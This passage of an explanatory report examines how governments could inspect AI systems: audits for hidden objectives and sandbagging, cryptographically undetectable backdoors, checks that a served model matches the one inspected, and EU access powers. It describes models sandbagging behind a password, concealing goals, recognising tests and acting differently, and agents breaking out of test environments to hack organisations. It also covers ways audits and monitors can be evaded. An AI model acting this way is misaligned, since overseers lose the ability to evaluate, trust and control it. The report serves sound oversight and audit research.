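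The proposed text in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister order an organisation to stop buying a vendor's products, or to modify, disable or remove those it already had. The minister would have to believe that using the products created, or could create, a risk to national security, and that the order was necessary and proportionate. Nobody would have to inspect the products first or find a flaw in them. The US ban on Kaspersky's software rested on similar reasoning.

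The proposed powers would also allow more secrecy than those used against Huawei. Under the telecommunications law, ministers had to designate a vendor publicly before acting against it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers would not have to do this under the new powers, or send the vendor a copy of the order. They would normally have to consult the vendor, but could skip this on national security grounds. They could also forbid the organisation that received the order from discussing it.

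Under some of the proposals, ministers would have to announce that they had issued an order and name the organisation that received it, which the telecommunications law does not require. They would also have to report to Parliament each year on the number of orders and the sectors affected. But the announcement would not have to name the vendor, and ministers could leave out other details for security or commercial reasons.

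Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, said the powers would let the government act "before a threat materialises". Secrecy might also prevent an attacker from learning which systems still contained a dangerous product, but it would keep the warning from the supplier's other customers. If the government ordered a water company to remove a supplier's software, a hospital could learn of the order without learning that its own computers ran the same software.

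The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

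## What would an inspector examine in an AI system?

HCSEC's inspectors examined source code and the binaries that Huawei built from it. An AI company has both, but its product also contains a model that no programmer wrote. An inspector who wants to know how the product behaves therefore also needs evidence such as the model's training data and the company's records of what the model has done in use.

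### The parts of a deployed system

A developer makes a language model by running training code, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights. The model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. In later stages it produces answers, which people or other programs score. These scores are the reward signals, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The company then runs the finished model on its servers, where serving software passes users' messages to the model and returns the replies. The company usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It also adds safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers.

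| Part | What an inspector could learn | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | How the company trained the model, and any mistakes in the procedure | What the model learned |
| Training data and reward signals | Which behaviour the company rewarded, on purpose or by accident | How the model behaves in situations unlike the training data |
| Weights | How the model responds to tests, retraining and measurements of its internal activity | Whether some untried input would change its behaviour |
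| System prompts | The company's standing instructions, in plain language | Whether the model follows them |
| Safeguards | What the company blocks, and where it has left gaps | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Serving software | Who can reach the weights, which model answers a request, and ordinary vulnerabilities | Why the model answers as it does |
| Logs | What the model did in real use, and what the company's monitoring caught | Anything the company did not record |
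| Internal test results | What the company knew, and when | Problems that its tests could not detect |

The system prompt is the easiest part to inspect, because people write it in ordinary sentences. An instruction to favour one government would be as obvious there as the number 7391 in the PIN checker. But a developer could also train the same preference into the model, and an inspector would not find it by reading the prompt.

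Training records and logs can expose serious mistakes without anyone having to interpret the weights. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks from its systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several failures the company disclosed. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not want) during a production training run, and had let unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led Anthropic to revise its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

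Someone who only talked to the finished model would have had little chance of finding the first two failures. An inspector with the company's records could look for all three, if the records were complete.

### Why nobody can read the weights

A very small network shows the difficulty. Suppose a vault should open when someone turns exactly one of its two keys. Write *a* = 1 if the first key is turned and 0 if not, and *b* likewise for the second. Training might produce this:

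```
first  = max(0, a + b)
second = max(0, a + b - 1)
output = first - 2 × second
```

The vault opens if the output is 1. With one key turned, the first line gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is 1. With both keys turned, the lines give 2 and 1, so the output is 0 and the vault stays shut. If someone changed the 2 in the last line to a 1, the output with both keys turned would also be 1, so the vault would open.

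A programmer could have written the rule as "*a* is not equal to *b*". The trained network contains only a few numbers, without names or comments, and the effect of each depends on the others. The easiest way to find out what they do is to try all four combinations of keys.

Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model used in several of the experiments below, has about 70 billion weights. An inspector reading one weight a second would need more than 2,200 years to read them all, and would still not know what the model does. Testing every input is also impossible, because users might type any text.

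Inspectors therefore experiment on the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is doubtful if a model can recognise a test and behave differently. METR (2026), an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, warned in March that such recognition may have weakened Anthropic's internal tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

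Inspectors who have the weights can also retrain the model. They show it a few correct answers to a type of question, adjust the weights slightly, and test it again. If its scores jump after very little training, it probably already had the ability, even though the earlier test didn't show it.

The weights also let inspectors measure what happens inside the model as it processes text. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a lie detector, for example, researchers run the model on honest and dishonest answers, record the activations, and fit a simple formula that separates the two groups. They can then apply this formula, called a probe, to new answers. In a technique called steering, they add a pattern associated with honesty to the activations as the model runs. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations into features that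 often correspond to recognisable topics.

### Planting a secret and looking for it

Researchers test which of these methods work by training a model to behave badly in a particular way, then asking auditors who don't know what the behavior is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then trained it further to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

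Marks and colleagues also used two techniques that later auditors adopted. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, it continues raw text outside any conversation. The model was trained to conceal its objective mainly in its replies as an assistant, so it might reveal it in another role.

The result was encouraging, but the auditors knew that the model had a hidden problem. A government inspector would not know that, and would need a method that can also recognize when a model has no such problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included this requirement in a harder test, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

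Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the blue team.

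In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three of the others. The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well that their answers looked genuine, while the other models' behavior looked suspicious.

The probes did better than the prompts. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but the double negatives set off false alarms, and the blue team found the conflicting results hard to trust.

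In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed. This raised its score to two out of five, the same score it would have got if it had labelled all five models as sandbagging.

Retraining was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an inspector who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the retrained model's score is useful even if nobody can tell why the original score was lower.

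The experiment involved one blue team and very few models, so it cannot give a reliable error rate. The red team also directly trained models to sandbag, as a malicious developer might. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that learned to sandbag another way could be easier or harder to catch.

### Does access to the weights help?

*AuditBench* tested many more models, using an AI auditor in place of human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right.

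| What the auditor could do, in addition to chatting | Type of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Black-box | 35.5 percent |
| Have the model continue many raw texts | Black-box | 58.0 percent |
| Have the model write many user messages | Black-box | 53.2 percent |
| Choose the opening words of many replies | Black-box | 51.6 percent |
| Read transcripts from an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9 percent |
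| Steer the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3 percent |

The three best methods all used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts. Without the second model, these methods did no better than ordinary chat, because the auditor often failed to use them or used them badly.

The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to AI regulation in a model trained to be sceptical of such regulation. The auditor then found the behaviour in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one of 16 by chat alone, but two of the black-box methods succeeded in 15 of 16. Steering models towards honesty hindered the audits, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then wasted time investigating.

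On the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over chat. Those models had learned from examples of the bad behaviour rather than documents describing it, and had undergone the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of the 56 models most resembles a real model with a hidden fault, so the average success rates may be a poor guide to what an inspector would achieve.

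These results give mixed support to Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The British experiment supports it, since retraining restored the hidden abilities when prompting could not. *AuditBench* supports it less, because looking inside the model helped less than good prompts from outside. However, its best black-box methods involve choosing the opening words of a reply or removing the conversation format altogether, which a user cannot do in an ordinary chat window. A regulator would have to ask for this access specifically, even if it never asked to see the weights.

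An audit's success also depends on what the auditor already knows. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studied models that secretly served a particular party's interests. Black-box methods missed the loyalty until the auditors learned whose interests to look for, and even then detection rose only modestly. A government that suspects a particular foreign state would therefore have a better starting point than one with only a general suspicion.

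### Back doors that no test can find

Unlike these experiments, a mathematical result rules out, for some models, the possibility that better tools will eventually catch every hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that a malicious developer can add to any machine learning model a back door that nobody can detect by testing the model's inputs and outputs.

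The proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can produce a signature for any message, and others can check the signature with a matching public key. They cannot feasibly forge one. Let *f* be the honest model. The developer delivers a different model, *f\**, that checks each input *x* for a signature:

```
f*(x) = whatever the attacker wants,  if x contains a valid signature
f*(x) = f(x),                         otherwise
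```

The developer of a model that approves loans, for instance, could hide a signature in tiny changes to an application's figures, and the model would approve any application the developer had signed. An inspector could distinguish this model from one without the back door only by submitting an input with a valid signature, which the inspector would have to forge without the secret key. Testers could find the PIN checker's back door by trying 10,000 numbers, but no feasible number of tests would find this one.

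This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. It does not guarantee that the back door will stay hidden from an inspector who has the model's weights, because the part of the network that checks signatures might look out of place.

For some models, the back door can go undetected in that inspection too. Goldwasser and colleagues consider methods that generate many random features, or ways of measuring the input, and then learn how much weight to give each. A malicious developer can choose features that look random but contain a secret pattern. If a further cryptographic assumption holds, an inspector cannot distinguish these from random features, even with the model's complete design, weights and training data. The developer needs to control only the random numbers, and can otherwise follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed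 data.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their proof for inspectors with full access is narrower, covering specific training methods and not the large language models that companies now sell. It also concerns the best back door a skilled attacker could build, so inspectors might still find a crude one, or a fault that arose by accident in training.

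Inspectors could also watch how the developer makes the model. If they supplied the random numbers for training and could confirm that the developer used them, the attack on random features would no longer work. As with Thompson's compiler, inspectors would need evidence of how the developer made the product, in this case the training run, as well as the finished weights.

### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

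Company records can change an outsider's judgement even when the outsider does not use the model. Anthropic's August 2026 report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

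Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

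METR soon received much deeper access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them company hardware and office space, according to the Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, but it could redact confidential information.

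For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions had generally not affected evidence that was important to the conclusions.

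California's reviewers were able to publish the substance of a flaw and keep only the details confidential. That is harder when the finding is itself a trade secret, such as how quickly a company's research is advancing. The public then has to rely on the evaluator's judgement. The evidence was hard to judge, because METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

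In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This review and the October one covered different kinds of risk, so comparing them does not show how much the deeper access changed METR's views.

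### Inspecting the ordinary software

Training code, serving software and many safeguards are ordinary programs, so inspectors can examine them much as HCSEC examined Huawei's, searching for known vulnerabilities, unsafe functions and outdated components. Flaws in this software can matter as much as flaws in the model, because an attacker who reaches the servers may be able to steal the weights or switch off the monitoring. In the summer of 2026, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal code, monitor settings and documents. They found new vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

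Reading all of the code would be slow. At the 100 lines an hour that California's reviewers estimated, a team of 40, about the size of HCSEC's, would read six million lines a year if each person spent 1,500 hours reading. That is a small part of a product the size of Windows. The team would also have to start again whenever the company rewrote something.

AI models can now do much of this searching. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as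 elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of attack testing in under three weeks.

Epoch AI, a research group, was not sure how much of this was due to the new model. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a widely used data transfer program that other AI tools had already searched. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

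Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws. That ability is dangerous in an attacker's hands, but it also helps an inspector, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thought its main practical advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, and expected the same of Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor that Anthropic released that June.

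Two companies also reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. So inspectors who rate each flaw by its impact, as HCSEC did, would also have to check what an attacker could do with several low-rated flaws together.

### What a team of forty could do

40 inspectors could have AI models search all of a company's code, and search it again after each update. Their work would shift from reading code to choosing what to investigate and checking the results. Early users told Axios that people still had to direct these models and validate what they found (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026).

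Checking reports of possible flaws can take up the time that the search saves. If each major release produces 1,000 reports and an inspector needs four hours to check each one, checking takes 4,000 hours per release. Fifteen releases would then take up all 60,000 of the team's working hours for the year. Fewer false alarms would therefore help the inspectors more than a longer list of suspected flaws.

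AI help would not settle whether a flaw was deliberate, and it would create a new conflict of interest. If the inspectors used Claude to examine Anthropic's code, they would be relying on the vendor's product to judge the vendor, much as they would if they used a vendor's compiler to inspect its code. A rival company's model would avoid that, but the inspectors might then have to send one company's confidential code to its competitor. An open model running on the inspectors' own computers would avoid both problems. It might find less, although the security company AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

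The team would find the trained model harder to inspect than the software. The British sandbagging audit took 240 person-hours for five models, so 40 people could run about 250 such audits a year. The team would have enough people, but it would still lack a reliable way to tell a model that is sandbagging from one that is not.

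## How could an inspector know that the AI model in use is the one examined?

An inspector's findings about a set of weights are useful to the public only if the company's servers run those weights. HCSEC could seldom match the code it read to the equipment in British networks. An AI company could run a model other than the one inspected more easily than an equipment vendor could ship different code, because the AI company's customers never receive the model.

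The company could show an inspector one set of weights and serve another. It could also serve the right weights with a different system prompt, weaker safeguards or lower numerical precision (fewer digits per weight). A router, the software that chooses which model answers a request, could send some requests to a model that nobody has examined.

Companies have ordinary reasons to make all of these changes:

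| Change | Ordinary reason | Why an inspector might care |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or serving software | Speed | Usually harmless; slightly different rounding |
| Numerical precision | Cheaper to run | May weaken the model or its safety training |
| System prompt | New features, corrections | Can redirect the model without changing its weights |
| Safeguards | Fewer wrongly blocked requests | May let through what inspectors saw blocked |
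| Router | Saves money, copes with busy periods | The answer may come from an unexamined model |
| Weights | Fixes a fault through more training | Earlier findings may no longer hold |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators assess a model once and then assume the company will keep serving it. The paper also describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Checking the model's weights would not have caught these changes.

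### Fingerprints of the weights

An inspector can hash the weight files like any other file, and the company can publish the hash without revealing the weights. The auditing method in *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the company publishing this hash, so that the company cannot later claim to have meant a different model.

The hash identifies a file but does not show which file the servers have loaded. Inspectors could visit a data centre and check the files there, but the company could load different ones the next day or answer requests from another building. A lower-precision copy of the same model also has a different hash, so inspectors would have to repeat the conversion to confirm where the copy came from.

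### Why one model gives different answers

An inspector could send the same request to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model, and compare the answers. The answers will often differ even if the company is honest, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates.

The answers can vary even when the model always picks the most likely token, because chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds the second 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

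Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same request 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely token.

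### Comparing many answers

Inspectors can statistically compare many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each source. Their test compares answers position by position and counts the differences. It reports a mismatch if answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source, by more than chance would explain.

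With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent against models altered by lower precision or a hidden watermark. It was much less able to detect a mild reduction to 16-bit precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Some services were further from those weights than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1.

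A company can evade this test by substituting only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from an 8-bit version of a model with genuine ones. When 20 percent of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag an honest company.

Honest companies can also fail tests of this kind. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's own system prompt can make the tests report a substitution that never happened. It proposes comparing which tools a model chooses, such as a search engine, instead of what it writes. But *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a new system prompt may change those choices too.

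*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish honest changes from substitution. It uses a trusted copy of the claimed model to calculate how unlikely that model was to write each answer. A change of settings tends to shift the likelihood of all the answers together. The test corrects for this shift, then counts the individual answers that remain very unlikely, because a substitute model produces such answers.

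On 26 services that appeared honest, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. When a substitute model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in fees. A version of Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to allow for the same variation in honest services, never detected the main substitutes at that rate.

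However, the test almost always failed to detect one substitute, the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. Even when this substitute answered 25 percent of requests, the test detected it only 7 percent of the time. This gap is worrying for an inspector because a developer can easily substitute its own previous release.

A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because a test covers only the prompts the auditor tried. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers and flagged one reseller's version of GPT-5, but cautions that passing the test does not certify that a service provides the model it claims to.

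Most of this research concerns models whose weights anyone can download. To use API-TAIL on a proprietary model, an inspector would need a copy of the weights on a computer that the company could not tamper with.

### How many random checks are enough?

Suppose a company sends 1 percent of requests, chosen at random, to another model, and the inspector has a perfect way of identifying that model's answers. Each check then has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

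```
0.99^300 = 0.049, or about 5 percent
```

The inspector would therefore catch the company about 95 percent of the time. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many customers the company has, so 300 would be enough even for a service that answers a billion requests a day.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What changes | Chance that 300 checks all miss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 percent |
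| The inspector identifies only half of the other model's answers | 22 percent |
| The company recognises 90 percent of the inspector's requests and answers them honestly | 74 percent |
| The company recognises all of them | 100 percent |

It is often hard to tell from a single answer that a company has substituted a different model. Guo and colleagues' method detected 42 to 99 percent of answers from a much smaller model, but only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of answers from an 8-bit version of the claimed model. They calculate that if a company substitutes 10 percent of its answers and an inspector can detect 1 percent of those, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching the company.

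More checks do not help if the company can recognise the inspector. It might notice the inspector's account, a well-known test question, or the same prompt arriving ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once to avoid detection. The company could also substitute the model only for one country or type of customer, so requests from anyone else would never reach the substitute.

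Guo and colleagues assume that the company cannot tell the inspector from an ordinary user. The inspector reveals their identity only after receiving the answer, and then demands proof of how the company produced it. A regulator with legal powers could go further and sample the stored requests of real users, which the company would have answered before anyone knew which ones the regulator would pick. But the regulator would be reading private conversations, and would have to make sure the company had not left any out.

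### Recomputing the answers

Once inspectors have a sample of requests and answers, they can recompute the answers on their own hardware. In the method proposed by Karvonen and colleagues, the company and the inspector share the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The inspector feeds the request and the company's answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same token at each point.

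More than 98 percent of the tokens matched when the company was honest. The method could distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and it added nothing to the company's costs. It was less reliable at detecting small changes when the inspector and the company used different chips. The inspector also has to know the complete input, including the system prompt. If the company secretly added an instruction, many of the tokens would probably not match.

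If inspectors allow for rounding differences, a dishonest company has some room to hide changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors often don't need to allow for them. Cankaya reproduced a model's internal calculations to the last bit when he knew the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Even with this information, he could not reproduce the results of a few routines for compressed models.

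In principle, a company could avoid sharing its weights by supplying a mathematical proof that it had run the right model, but such proofs still take far too long to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

### Signed reports from the chips

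Some processors can report what they are running. They have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor calculates a hash of what it loads there and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature remotely, a process called remote attestation.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect an inspection to later answers:

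1. The company loads its weights into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the tests. Neither can see the other's material.
2. The processor runs the tests and signs a report that links the result to the hash of the weights.
3. When the company later serves the model, the sealed area refuses to run weights with a different hash.
4. Each answer comes with a signed report, which the user can check against the published audit.

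Their prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected AI chip. Newer AI chips have their own sealed areas, which are much cheaper to use. Cai and colleagues found that using them reduced the total output of Nvidia's H100 by less than 3 percent when it handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15 percent when it handled one. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a system that extends the protection across 72 chips, according to VentureBeat. This matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip.

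Customers of the big cloud services cannot yet rely on this method. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers signed reports for its models' answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology needs more research before regulators can depend on it for AI chips.

Signed reports also require trust in the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack sealed areas. *Trust, but verify* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a company could run the approved model in a sealed area but use something else to answer the public's requests. Schnabl and colleagues' fourth step addresses this objection only if somebody checks the reports on individual answers. The reports also cover only what is inside the sealed area, so if the router or the safeguards run outside it, the company can change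 them without affecting the signature.

### A model that keeps changing

All of these checks compare the model in use with one an inspector has already examined, and the examined model may soon be out of date. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June, so a seven-week review like California's would have taken most of the time between them.

Providers also change models without renaming them. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months in 2025 and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 a year for each service. Monitoring one service this way would cost about $0.14 a year. They asked four of the providers about the changes. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

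The study found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, and almost all the suspected changes were in models with downloadable weights, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the leading developers adjusted their own models in 2026. The method also works only if a service reveals its probabilities, and only 23 percent of the services that could be reached did so. It cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of chip.

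If a government approves a model by name, the company can keep the name and change almost everything else. Approving an exact version, with its weights, prompt and safeguards, is much more precise, but the approval lapses with every small correction. The government could instead approve the company's process for making changes. That would cover future versions, but managers could still authorise a harmful change, as they could under Kaspersky's audited controls.

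An inspection would probably work best if it applied to an exact version and set rules for each type of change. New weights would need new tests. For a new system prompt, the company could give inspectors the text and repeat a shorter set of tests, while a change of chips might need only a comparison of outputs. Inspectors would review whether the company was classifying its changes honestly and use random checks to look for unreported ones.

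Urgent repairs would need an exception. If a company discovers that users can easily get around a safeguard, requiring approval first would delay the fix. The company could make the repair immediately and submit it for inspection afterwards, as long as it kept the previous version so that inspectors could compare the two.

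## What may governments inspect at AI companies now?

Inspectors can check that the model in use is the one they examined only if they have a trusted copy of the weights, the system prompt and a sample of real requests. Most governments have no clear legal right to demand these. The main exception is the European Union, where the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand deep access to AI models and fine companies that refuse.

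### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most of the high-risk systems.

Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission can begin by asking a company for the documentation that the Act requires it to draw up and any other information needed to judge compliance. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can request access through an API, the interface that lets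 other programs use a model, or through other technical means, "including source code".

The European Commission's detailed rules of July 2026 go much further. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it among the things the Commission may demand. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and may receive every level of access that the company gives its employees. Anthropic gave METR's staff similar access in October 2026, but voluntarily.

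The rules also make it harder for a company to undermine an evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed and order the company to stop logging what the evaluators do. Without those logs, the company would find it harder to learn the test questions and train its next model to pass.

A company might argue in court that these rules exceed the Act, which mentions APIs and source code but not weights. The Act's reference to other "appropriate technical means" is broad enough that the Commission would probably win.

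The gap is clearer for people and premises. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Act does not directly empower the Commission to conduct interviews, take statements or carry out inspections, except when the Commission takes on the powers of a national authority. Other EU digital laws grant these powers directly. An evaluator might therefore have a model's weights but no right to question the engineers who trained it.

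The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule guards against the conflict of interest in California, where voting machine companies paid the laboratories that tested their products. The rule could also exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because many of them work with AI companies.

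National authorities have a narrower right to source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can see a high-risk system's documentation and the data its developer used for training and testing. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after other tests and audits were not enough. The EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Authorities will therefore have little reason to use this power until those rules apply.

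### The price of refusing

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €100 million would be €15 million, since 3 percent of its turnover is only €3 million.

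The same maximum fine applies whether a company refuses access, gives misleading information or breaks the Act's other rules. A company that expected an evaluation to uncover a serious breach might prefer to refuse access and pay the fine. The Commission's stronger threat is to restrict or withdraw the model, much as Bowen withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the law.

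### How far the EU has gone

The Commission has used its power to request information, but it has not announced any compulsory evaluation of a model. On September 1, it said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

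OpenAI and Anthropic attracted particular attention because their AI agents had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

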